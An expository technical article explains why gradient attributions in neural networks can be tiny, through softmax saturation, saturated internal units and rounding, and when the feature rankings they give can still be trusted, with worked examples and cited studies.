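# Why gradient attributions can be tiny, and when their ranking can still be read

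## What a gradient attribution measures

Feature attribution scores each input of a neural network for its part in one particular output. If a network labels a photograph as a gazelle, an attribution gives every pixel a number, and a user who sorts the pixels by that number hopes to find the gazelle's pixels at the top. Gradient attributions base these scores on the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. They take little computation, since the software that trains a network already computes such rates, and they don't change the network. Sometimes every score is near 1e-5 (0.00001) or even 1e-9, and whether the ranking still means anything depends on how the scores became so small.

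### The function and its gradient

A gradient attribution explains one output number at a time, so the user of a classifier with a thousand classes must first pick one score, such as the score for "gazelle". With its weights fixed, the trained network is then a function f that takes a list of features x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a single number f(x). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes that number to be the logit, the raw score of a class before the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) allows either the logit or the probability, so a published attribution is ambiguous if the choice of output isn't stated. The features can also be neurons inside the network instead of raw inputs, and Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of a software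 library for attribution, covers versions of the same methods for them.

The gradient of feature i is the slope of f in the direction of that feature, at the input in question:

gradientᵢ = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

A gradient attribution is measured in units of output per unit of input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified using it on image classifiers by comparing the network's score with a linear one. If a class score is a weighted sum of pixels, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. Close to a given image, a deep network's score behaves almost like a weighted sum, so the slopes at that image can serve as the weights. Simonyan and his co-authors dropped the signs of the slopes, kept the largest value among each pixel's colour channels and ranked the pixels by the result. The argument depends on the fact that all pixels share one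 scale.

Multiplying each slope by the feature's own value gives gradient × input:

(gradient × input)ᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Moving xᵢ to 0 should lower the output by roughly the slope times xᵢ, so the score is in units of the output. But a feature whose value is zero always scores zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that where 0 stands for black, the map for a black ball on a white background will therefore never highlight the ball.

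Zero may be the wrong point of comparison, and on a curved function the slope at one end of a long interval can be a poor guide to the rest. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients (IG) partly for this reason. The user names a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image, or a zero vector in place of a word. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by each feature's distance from its baseline value:

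IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points, and Sundararajan and his co-authors give a working range of 20 to 300 points.

IG scores have a property that the same paper names completeness. They add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

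Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

This follows from the chain rule. As α goes from 0 to 1, the output moves from f(x′) to f(x), and the chain rule splits its rate of change at each step into one term per feature. A feature's IG score is its own term added up over the whole path. Gradient × input lacks this property in general. Sarpong and Commey write that it is complete only when f is linear, which is slightly too strict. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that gradient × input equals IG with a zero baseline whenever scaling all the inputs by a positive number scales the output by the same number. A network of ReLUs (units that pass positive values and turn negative ones into zero) scales this way if it has no bias terms, and it can be far from linear.

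SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, also averages gradients, but near the input. It adds random noise to the input n times and takes the mean of the n gradients:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) × Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

Each εₖ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The motivation for averaging is that an image network's gradients can fluctuate under changes to the image too small for a person to see. On the Inception image classifier, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. The result still has the units of a gradient, and if the signs are kept, it is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of f. This equivalence no longer holds for the formula in some accounts, including Sarpong and Commey's, which averages absolute values. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*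 (2017) adds that averaging keeps any sensitivity the underlying method has to a transformation of the input.

### A linear function worked by hand

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with two investments, x₁ and x₂, and a model of the total capital after ten years:

C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂

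The investor puts $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10) for any amounts invested. Gradient × input is 1.05 × 100,000 = 105,000 for x₁ and 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 for x₂. (The paper gives 1,000 for x₂, which is a misprint; its total of $115,000 is correct.) For IG, the baseline is no investment. The slope is the same at every point on the path, so the average slope is also (1.05, 10). Multiplying it by the distances from the baseline, 100,000 and 1,000, gives an IG of (105,000, 10,000). These add up to 115,000, which is C minus its baseline value of zero.

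The gradient therefore ranks x₂ ahead by nearly ten to one, while gradient × input and IG rank x₁ ahead by more than ten to one. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures where an additional dollar would add the most capital, and the other two measure which investment produced most of the $115,000. Removing only x₁ lowers the capital by $105,000, and removing only x₂ lowers it by $10,000, which matches the ranking from gradient × input and IG.

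The ranking still depends on the baseline. If the investor already held $99,000 of x₁ and none of x₂ before the latest purchases, and wants to account only for what those purchases added, IG from that baseline is (1,050, 10,000), and x₂ ranks first again.

### Small changes and removals

A gradient describes how the output responds to an infinitesimal change in a feature, but most people who ask for an attribution want to know what would happen if the feature were removed. Wang and colleagues likewise consider a feature important if removing it sharply changes the prediction. Ancona and colleagues call the plain gradient a local attribution, and use "global" for scores that estimate a feature's effect relative to a baseline. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) uses the same division and recommends comparing methods only within each kind. The vocabulary is not settled,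 though. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) separates methods that measure how sensitive the output is to perturbations from methods that remove features to find out how predictive they are, and it classes every other local method in its comparison as a sensitivity method.

The choice matters in *Beyond Attention* (2026), which studies a transformer that distinguishes patients with inflammatory bowel disease from healthy people by their gut microbes. A species can rank high in IG just because its abundance is far from the baseline. The study therefore also reports the average gradient along the same path, without multiplying by distance. This highlights species to which the model's output is highly sensitive, even when their abundance is close to the baseline.

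For a linear function with a zero baseline, gradient × input exactly equals the effect of removing a feature, as in the investments example. Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient × input, IG and the other methods they compare match the effect of removing every possible group of features if and only if the model behaves linearly. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that, for a smooth enough model, any attribution that satisfies completeness and a few other common requirements is gradient × input plus a remainder that depends on how far the model is from linear.

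A single multiplication is enough to break the agreement. Sarpong and Commey take f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). Both slopes are 1, so gradient × input is (1, 1). These scores match the effect of removing either feature, which lowers the output from 1 to 0, but they add up to 2 when the output is only 1. IG from a zero baseline gives (½, ½), which adds up to 1 but doesn't match the effect of removing either feature.

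Ancona and colleagues tested how much this matters in real networks by setting random groups of features to zero and correlating the change in output with the sum of each group's attributions. On a very shallow network for film reviews, the correlation was almost perfect for all the methods. In more complex models, deleting one feature at a time better identified the few most important features, while integrated gradients better captured the joint effect of many. On Inception V3, the largest image network in the test, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of the change.

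### How a score becomes small

None of these definitions gives attributions a natural scale. In the investment model, reporting the capital in billions of dollars reduces the slope for x₁ from 1.05 to 1.05e-9, though the model is otherwise the same. Recording x₁ in cents reduces the slope by another factor of a hundred but leaves gradient × input unchanged. The size of the scores also depends on the number of features. Sundararajan and colleagues define IG for an output between 0 and 1, so by completeness the scores for a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels can add up to no more than 1, and their average is at most 1e-4 however confident the network is. A reader can't interpret a score of 1e-5 or 1e-9 without knowing the chosen output, the units of the inputs and the number of features.

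Small attributions may or may not preserve the order of the features. Suppose that removing features A, B and C would lower a class score by 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the score is close enough to linear for gradient × input to recover those values. Suppose also that the attributions the user sees are much smaller. This can happen in three ways.

| | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removal on the class score | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | A, B, C |
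| Common factor of 1e-5 | 8e-6 | 3e-6 | 1e-6 | A, B, C |
| Factors of 1e-6, 1e-5 and 1e-4 | 8e-7 | 3e-6 | 1e-5 | C, B, A |
| Rounding (exact scores 8e-9, 3e-9, 1e-9) | 0 | 0 | 1e-7 | C, then a tie |

A common factor is a single number that multiplies every feature's gradient. It appears when the user explains some rising function h of the class score instead of the score itself, because the chain rule multiplies every gradient by the same slope h′. A is still eight times C, and dividing by the factor, here 1e-5, restores the original figures. A different photograph has a different factor, so the user cannot merge scores from two photographs into one ranking.

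When the factor differs between features, the ranking can reverse completely, as it does here. A saturated unit, one on a flat stretch of its curve, can shrink the gradients of only the features that act through it. For the plain gradient, measuring features in different units can have a similar effect. The scores alone don't reveal the distortion. The list 1e-5, 3e-6, 8e-7 is as clearly ordered as the undistorted one, and multiplying it by 100,000 to make it readable leaves C ranked first.

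Rounding causes a different kind of error, which can change the ranking. Suppose the computer keeps seven significant digits, about what the common 32-bit format holds, and that each score is the difference between two contributions that nearly cancel. A's contributions are 0.500000044 and 0.500000036. Both round to 0.5000000, so their difference becomes 0. The same happens to B's, which are 0.500000042 and 0.500000039. C's are 0.5000000505 and 0.5000000495, which lie on either side of a rounding boundary, so they become 0.5000001 and 0.5000000 and leave a difference of 1e-7. The weakest feature now ranks first, with a hundred times its correct score, and rescaling cannot separate A from B because rounding removed the digits that distinguished them. In this example the error came from subtracting numbers at least sixty million times larger than their difference, not from the small size of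 the scores alone. Seven digits are enough to store A's score of 8e-9 accurately when it is the result of a multiplication.

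## How the choice of output shrinks the gradient

Gradient attributions can be 1e-5 or 1e-9 just because the network is nearly certain of its prediction. Softmax flattens as a probability approaches 0 or 1, which shrinks the gradients for all of an input's features by the same factor, so in exact arithmetic their order stays the same. Users can avoid the shrinkage by explaining a different output, but one common choice, the logit of a single class, can change the order.

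### From logits to log-odds

The last layer of a classifier returns one logit per class. Let z be the logit of the class that the user wants explained, and let zⱼ stand for the logits of its rivals, with j running over all the other classes. Softmax converts z into a probability p by taking exponentials and dividing by their total:

p = exp(z) / (exp(z) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

The log-probability is log p, which is 0 for a certain prediction and negative otherwise. The cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training a classifier usually minimises, is −log p when the explained class is the correct one. The log-odds L compare p with the probability of all the rivals together, and substituting the softmax formula gives

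L = log(p/(1−p)) = z − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

All logarithms here are natural. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of one half, and log-odds have no upper or lower limit. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that raising one logit by c, with the others fixed, raises the log-odds of its class by exactly c, whatever its starting probability.

Solving the definition of L for p gives p = 1/(1 + exp(−L)), an S-shaped curve whose slope is

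dp/dL = exp(−L) / (1 + exp(−L))² = p(1−p)

Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to all the features at once. By the chain rule,

∇p = p(1−p) ∇L

and because the slope of log p with respect to p is 1/p,

∇log p = (1−p) ∇L

The gradient of the loss is the gradient of log p with the sign reversed. These formulas hold for any number of classes because L depends only on p.

The rivals' part becomes visible if one differentiates softmax directly, as Lerma and Lucas (2023) do in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* In the notation used here, their result is ∇p = p[(1−p)∇z − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ], where pⱼ is the probability of rival j. Taking 1−p out of the bracket leaves p(1−p) multiplied by

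∇L = ∇z − Σⱼ qⱼ∇zⱼ

where qⱼ = pⱼ/(1−p) is rival j's share of the probability that the explained class does not hold. So the gradient of the log-odds is the gradient of the class's own logit minus a weighted average of the rivals' gradients, and the closest rival has the most weight.

### How small the factor becomes

| Probability p | Log-odds | Factor for p: p(1−p) | Factor for log p: 1−p |
|---|---|---|---|
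| 0.00001 | −11.5 | 1e-5 | about 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 0.99999 | 11.5 | 1e-5 | 1e-5 |
| 0.999999999 | 20.7 | 1e-9 | 1e-9 |

Suppose the log-odds rise by 1 for each unit of some feature. At log-odds of 11.5, the gradient of the probability with respect to that feature is about 1e-5, and at log-odds of 20.7 it is about 1e-9. A confident prediction alone can therefore explain the magnitudes that users report, without any fault in the network or the attribution method.

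Even small classifiers can be this confident. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) studied attacks that follow the gradient of the loss to find a slight change to an image that alters the prediction. On one of their networks, which had six layers and about 85 per cent test accuracy, many of the images on which an attack failed had a loss below 1e-8. A loss that small almost equals 1−p, the factor on its gradient, so that factor was also below 1e-8. Lee and Chandrakasan trace the small losses to large gaps between the logits. Scaling up a layer's weights widens the gaps in its output proportionally, and these networks had no penalty on large weights.

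A small p(1−p) doesn't always mean that the model is confident. A language model that is undecided among 50,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) gives each a probability of 2e-5, and the gradient of any one of those probabilities has a factor of about 2e-5. The gradient of log p hardly shrinks here. The loss has a tiny gradient only when the network is confident and correct. If it is confident in the wrong class, 1−p for the correct class is close to 1, so the gradient of the loss hardly shrinks.

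### One input and many inputs

The gradients of p, log p and the log-odds at a single input differ only by a positive factor, so they rank the features identically. The gradient of the loss has the opposite signs but gives the same ranking by absolute size. These rankings also agree for gradient × input, but they may not for IG or SmoothGrad, which average over points where the factor differs.

A comparison by Lerma and Lucas fits this. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap by weighting the channels of a convolutional layer according to their gradients at one input. In Lerma and Lucas's example on the image network VGG19, the Grad-CAM maps for p and log p were almost indistinguishable. The maps for the two outputs differed with RSI Grad-CAM, which accumulates gradients over a series of inputs between a baseline and the image.

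A feature's probability gradient can differ greatly in size between photographs even when its log-odds gradient is the same. Suppose the network gives the explained class a probability of 0.6 in one photograph and 0.99999 in another. The factors p(1 − p) are 0.24 and about 1e-5, so the feature's probability gradient is about 24,000 times larger in the first photograph. A threshold such as "ignore everything below 1e-4" could keep the feature in the first photograph and discard it in the second.

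Averaging over a dataset hides the same problem. If 99 photographs have a probability of 0.99999 and one has a probability of 0.6, and their log-odds gradients are similar in size, the uncertain photograph supplies 99.6 per cent of the average size of the probability gradient. The average ranking is then in effect the ranking for that one photograph. Averaging the log-odds gradients instead removes this weighting.

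Effects on a single input also have the same order in p and in log-odds when the changes are too large for a gradient to describe. Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Because p rises whenever the log-odds rise, the replacement that raises p the most on a given prompt also raises the log-odds the most. But the relative sizes of the effects depend on which output is measured. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. The order can therefore differ between p and log-odds when effects are averaged over many prompts.

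*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a disagreement of this kind in GPT-2 XL on prompts that ask for a fact about a subject. Both outputs show an effect at the subject's last token, but the reported ratio is 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with the difference between two logits. When the prompt is corrupted with random noise, the ratios are 1.74 and 0.77. The curve of softmax may not account for the whole gap, since a difference between two logits also leaves out all other candidate tokens.

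### Why taking the logarithm is not enough

Replacing p with log p, which software often already computes as part of the loss, removes the shrinkage only where p is close to 0. *Forbidden Facts* gives the example of a prediction that rises from 99 to 99.9999 per cent. The logit rises by 9.22, but log p rises by only 0.01. The paper therefore uses log-odds to rank 1,057 components of Llama-2-7b-chat by their part in suppressing an answer that the prompt forbids. Heimersheim and Nanda show the same flattening in GPT-2 medium as it completes a sentence about the location of the Eiffel Tower. The log-probability of the right answer levels off after layer 17, although the model's confidence can still increase much more.

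The gradient of the log-odds doesn't contain the factor p(1−p). A user can compute the log-odds of class k from the logits as zₖ − log Σ_{j≠k} exp(zⱼ), then differentiate. Dividing existing probability gradients by p(1−p) gives the same result in exact arithmetic, but fails once p has been rounded to 1.

Another remedy is to use a logit difference, z − zᵣ, where r is one chosen rival class. This equals log p − log pᵣ because the shared softmax denominator cancels. As the network becomes more certain, log p levels off but log pᵣ keeps falling, so the difference doesn't flatten.

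Lee and Chandrakasan found nearly the same remedy while trying to fix their attacks. They replaced the correct class in the loss with the second most likely one. When p is close to 1, the gradient of this new loss is approximately ∇z − ∇zᵣ, the gradient of the difference between the top class's logit and the runner-up's. The change made a one-step attack succeed on up to 11 per cent more images. That attack uses only the sign of each slope, which a positive common factor cannot change, so a shrunken gradient could not have made it fail if the arithmetic were exact. Lee and Chandrakasan attribute the failures to limited numerical precision.

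They also tried dividing all the logits by a constant greater than 1, which generally worked less well. Dividing the logits makes the rivals' shares qⱼ more equal, so with more than two classes it can change which features rank highest.

### A single logit can rank features differently

The gradient of the logit z has no factor of p(1−p) either, and z is easy to obtain, but it leaves out the competing classes. Suppose a network that recognises gazelles, impalas and trucks is confident that a photograph shows a gazelle, and gives 90 per cent of the remaining probability to impala and 10 per cent to truck. Feature A responds to slender legs, which gazelles and impalas share, and feature B responds to the shape of the horns, which differs between them. The slopes might be as follows.

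| Output | Slope for A | Slope for B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazelle logit | 3 | 1 | A, B |
| Impala logit | 3 | −1 | A, B |
| Truck logit | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Gazelle log-odds | 0.3 | 1.9 | B, A |
| Gazelle minus impala | 0 | 2 | B, A |
| Gazelle minus truck | 3 | 1 | A, B |

The gradient of the gazelle logit ranks the legs first because they raise that logit the most. But they raise the impala logit just as much, so they have little effect on the probability of "gazelle". The gradients of the log-odds and the probability rank the horns first. Lerma and Lucas work out the extreme case, in which a feature raises every logit at the same rate K. The gradient of each logit with respect to that feature is K, which can be any size, but the gradient of every probability is zero.

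Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, since the logits of the whole vocabulary can move together. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both logits and probabilities. Probabilities distinguish a change in the answer's own logit from a drift in all of them, and can be compared between models whose logits have different scales. Logits show which components push an answer down. Softmax can hide this effect, because the answer's probability may be near 0 with or without those components.

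### The objection to logit gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) argue in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that an individual logit is meaningless on its own. Adding the same function g of the input to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because the factor exp(g) cancels between the numerator and denominator. The loss and its gradient are therefore unchanged too. But the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g, and g can be any function, so two networks that make identical predictions can have completely different logit attributions.

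Lerma and Lucas built such a network in a companion paper, *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023). They took VGG19, summed the activations in the upper-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the upper-left corner, whether the target class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the added connection, because the loss doesn't depend on it.

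This shows that logit gradients can mislead badly, but not how far they mislead in an unaltered network, and Srinivas and Fleuret call it puzzling that logit gradients look so orderly in practice. They propose that the logits also act as an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients partly describe that model instead of the decision between classes. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer image network with penalties that made the implicit model better or worse. They then replaced the pixels that each version's gradients ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy remained. Gradients from the networks with the better implicit model identified the unimportant pixels most reliably. This held even when accuracy was measured on the standard network, so those gradients described the standard network better than its own logit gradients did.

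Srinivas and Fleuret advise against tools based on logit gradients, but their argument concerns individual logits. The term g cancels in a logit difference, because (z + g) − (zᵣ + g) = z − zᵣ. It also cancels in the log-odds, which depend only on the probability.

Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences more than any other output for patching experiments, and part of their reasoning also applies to gradients. A logit difference lets the user choose which contrast to explain. For the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" isn't affected by anything that only makes names in general more likely. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, each component adds its output to a running sum, and the logits are an almost linear function of that sum. A component can therefore easily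 add a fixed amount to a logit difference, but not to a probability.

The drawback is that the result depends on the chosen rival. In the gazelle example, comparing with "truck" ranks the legs first again. That ranking is correct for the question "why a gazelle and not a truck?" but wrong for "why a gazelle and not something else?", which calls for the log-odds. A logit difference can also rise because the rival's logit fell. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that if a model starts out confident in the wrong answer, any damage that pushes its predictions towards uniform will look like an improvement, and they recommend checking the two answers separately.

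Lerma and Lucas mostly favor probabilities, but concede that methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, may do better with logits. For a gradient at a single input, log-odds make this compromise unnecessary, because their gradient gives the same ranking as the probability's gradient and doesn't vanish.

Experiments have not settled whether probabilities or logits are the better output to use. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods of the Grad-CAM family tended to do better with probabilities and path-averaging methods with logits, while results for plain gradient methods fluctuated. For a plain gradient, the two rankings can differ only because of the other classes' logits or rounding, so there is little reason to expect the same output to do better on every network.

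### A gradient that is exactly zero

Some users want to explain the whole output distribution instead of one class. A common measure for this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original probabilities pⱼ with the probabilities p′ⱼ after some change to the input or to the network's internals:

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/p′ⱼ)

The KL divergence, summed over all the classes, is 0 when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise, so an unmodified run is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. The formula for the gradient gives the same result. Lerma and Lucas show that the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability. The KL divergence differs from the cross-entropy only by a constant, so its derivative with respect to logit j is p′ⱼ − pⱼ. On an unmodified run every one of these differences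 is 0, so by the chain rule the gradient with respect to every feature is also 0.

Rescaling cannot recover a ranking from these zeros. If software returns values such as 1e-9 here, they are rounding errors, and their order is meaningless.

The problem arose in research on circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. Earlier work had recommended KL divergence for finding circuits by activation patching, which actually replaces activations and needs no gradient. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) wanted to replace those experiments with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate their results. They pointed out that the estimate fails if every gradient is zero, and they used task-specific outputs, such as a logit difference, instead of KL divergence.

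What remains at the bottom of the valley is its curvature. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) gives the approximation for a small change Δz in the logits:

KL ≈ ½ Δzᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Δz

Here p is the full list of probabilities, and diag(p) is the matrix with that list on its diagonal. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses this curvature to measure the influence of each input token, and shows that computing it exactly requires only first derivatives of the network. But the curvature also shrinks when the network is confident. If a change raises only the explained class's logit, by a small amount δ, the formula reduces to ½p(1−p)δ², where p is now that class's probability. At a probability of 0.99999, p(1−p) is about 1e-5, the same factor as before, so it is again difficult to compare one input with another.

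Another option is to compute gradients at points away from the minimum. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes EAP-IG-KL, which combines attribution patching with the path averaging of IG and uses KL divergence as the output. The gradient must be zero only at the unmodified end of the path, so the average can still carry information. However, it measures how far a component moves the distribution, not whether the move is towards or away from the correct answer. *Beyond Patching* notes that the method can therefore miss components that matter because they work against the task.

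## Saturated units inside the network

Every feature affects a probability through the same final softmax, so a saturated softmax shrinks all the gradients by the same factor. Units inside the network can also saturate, but each carries the influence of some features more than others. A saturated unit can therefore shrink an important feature's gradient by a factor of a million while leaving an unimportant feature's gradient unchanged, which changes the ranking.

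### Where each activation function is flat

A typical unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and applies a fixed curve φ, the activation function, to the total u. A small change in u changes the unit's output by φ′(u) times as much, so almost nothing gets through where the curve is flat. The standard examples of saturation involve three curves:

sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), with slope sigmoid(u) × (1 − sigmoid(u))

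tanh(u) = 2 × sigmoid(2u) − 1, with slope 1 − tanh²(u)

ReLU(u) = max(0, u), with slope 0 below zero and 1 above it

| Input u | Sigmoid slope | Tanh slope | ReLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 4.5e-5 | 8.2e-9 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | undefined (software usually returns 0) |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 1.8e-4 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.5e-5 | 8.2e-9 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.1e-9 | 1.7e-17 | 1 |

The sigmoid, which also converts log-odds to probabilities, levels off at 0 and 1. Tanh levels off at −1 and 1, at inputs about half as large. In exact arithmetic, neither slope ever reaches zero. A ReLU never saturates for positive inputs, but its slope is exactly zero for negative inputs, so rescaling can't recover the gradients it blocks. Most current language models use smooth variants of ReLU, such as GELU and SiLU, whose slopes are close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to 1 for large positive ones.

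A ReLU can also make a score jump. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99, gradient × input is 0. At x = 10.01 it is 10.01, although the unit's output has risen only to 0.01.

### How the slopes multiply

If a feature reaches the output through a single chain of three units, the chain rule multiplies every weight and every slope along the way:

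∂f/∂x = w₁φ′(u₁) × w₂φ′(u₂) × w₃φ′(u₃)

Three sigmoids in series, each with an input of 5 and a weight of 1, give a gradient of 0.0066³, or about 3e-7. None of them is severely saturated, since each has an output of 0.993. Larger weights can offset the shrinkage, and weights of 10 would raise the gradient to 3e-4. A sigmoid network can also have tiny gradients without any saturation, because the slope of a sigmoid is at most 0.25. Across ten layers with weights of 1, the gradient is therefore at most about 1e-6.

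Real networks connect each feature to the output through many chains, and the gradient is the sum over all of them. With one layer of hidden units it is

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σₖ vₖ φ′(uₖ) wₖᵢ

where wₖᵢ is the weight from feature i to unit k, and vₖ is the weight from unit k to the output. If all the units have the same slope, it comes out of the sum as a common factor and the order of the features survives. If the slopes differ, features that act mainly through flat units drop down the ranking. A single chain without a flat unit can be enough to give a feature a normal gradient.

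### A reversed ranking

The function f(a, b) = sigmoid(10a) + 0.01b has a tiny gradient for a at the point a = 2, b = 1. The sigmoid's input there is 20, where its slope is 2.1e-9, and multiplying by the weight of 10 gives a gradient of about 2e-8.

| | a | b | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.1e-8 | 0.01 | b, a |
| Gradient × input | 4.1e-8 | 0.01 | b, a |
| Fall in output when the feature is set to 0 | 0.5 | 0.01 | a, b |

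The gradient ranks b above a by a factor of nearly 500,000, but removing a lowers f fifty times as much as removing b does. Choosing a different output solved the softmax problem, but it doesn't help here because the gradient of any increasing function of f still ranks b above a.

If both features instead go through the same sigmoid, g(a, b) = sigmoid(10a + 0.01b), the gradients at a = 2, b = 1 are 2e-8 and 2e-11. Their ratio is 1,000 to 1, the same as the ratio of the weights, because the slope of the shared unit multiplies both. The removal effects, about 0.5 and 2e-11, are in the same order. A user who saw only the gradients would probably distrust these because both are tiny, and accept those from the first example because b has a normal-looking score there, even though only the tiny gradients match the order of the removal effects.

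### Redundant features

Saturation can also hide two features from each other. Let

f(a, b) = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b))

This function equals a + b until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At a = b = 1 the ReLU's input is −1, so its slope is zero and both gradients are exactly zero. Shrikumar and her co-authors use this network to show that removing one feature at a time can also fail. Setting either a or b to 0 leaves a sum of 1, so the output doesn't change, but setting both to 0 lowers it from 1 to 0. Removing one feature at a time would have revealed the bad ranking in the sigmoid example, but here it gives both features a score of zero, as the gradient does.

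Their method, DeepLIFT, replaces each unit's slope with a ratio of changes relative to a reference input. With a = b = 0 as the reference, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio is ½ although the slope is zero, and each feature gets a score of ½. IG with the same baseline gives the same scores.

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, created this situation in an image network trained on ImageNet. They placed two patches on a background of random noise and optimised the pixels until either patch alone produced the same class output as both together. A good method should give the two patches similar scores, so they correlated the patches' total attributions. The correlation was 0.31 for the plain gradient and 0.21 for IG, so by this measure IG did no better. It was −0.68 for Extremal Perturbation, which looks for the smallest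 region that preserves the prediction and therefore tends to select only one patch. The correlation doesn't measure how small the gradients were. Khakzar and colleagues also warn that a method may highlight both patches only because it highlights everything. The plain gradient did poorly on their separate test, which used a patch that had no effect on the explained class.

Redundancy doesn't always make gradients small, because a gradient vanishes only where the function is flat, and a spare feature alone doesn't make it flat. At a = 1, b = 0.99, the gradient of max(a, b) with respect to a is 1, though removing a lowers the output by only 0.01. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found something similar in small transformers trained to sort numbers. Some early components had large gradients, but removing one of them lowered accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points on average,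 while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. These were gradients of the loss with respect to weights, not attributions for inputs, so the result bears on attribution only indirectly.

### Early evidence from trained networks

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) tested whether a trained network saturates in practice, using Inception, a 22-layer image classifier with the 2014 GoogLeNet design. They multiplied the pixel intensities of thirty random ImageNet photographs by a number α, which they raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The softmax score of the top class levelled off for every photograph, and for most of them by about α = 0.2.

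The final softmax can't fully explain the flattening. The curves also flattened for photographs whose final score was well below 1, and so did the logits and the activations of the intermediate layers. In the deepest Inception layer, which has 50,176 units, the cosine distance to the activations for the original photograph was below 0.01 once α passed 0.6.

The network labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. In dimmed copies of the photograph, the gradients were much larger, and the largest ones lay on the camera. Softmax accounts for some of the difference in size, since its factor of p(1−p) is only 0.006 at a score of 0.9938. But that factor is the same for every pixel, so it can't have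 moved the largest gradients off the camera.

The pattern also held across 150 images. Blacking out the 5,000 pixels that IG ranked highest lowered the score more than blacking out the gradient's top 5,000. According to the paper, however, images with missing pixels look unnatural, so a score may fall only because the network wasn't trained on anything like them.

A flat brightness curve does not show that each pixel's gradient × input score is small. By the chain rule, the curve's slope at α = 1 is Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ, the sum of these scores, which can also be near zero when large positive and negative scores cancel. A flat curve also does not show that saturated units caused the flatness. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the logits would keep growing in proportion to the brightness. The GoogLeNet design has bias terms, and it also has layers that divide activations by the size of neighbouring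 ones, which makes later layers less sensitive to brightness. The study showed that Inception's output is flat along this path but did not determine why.

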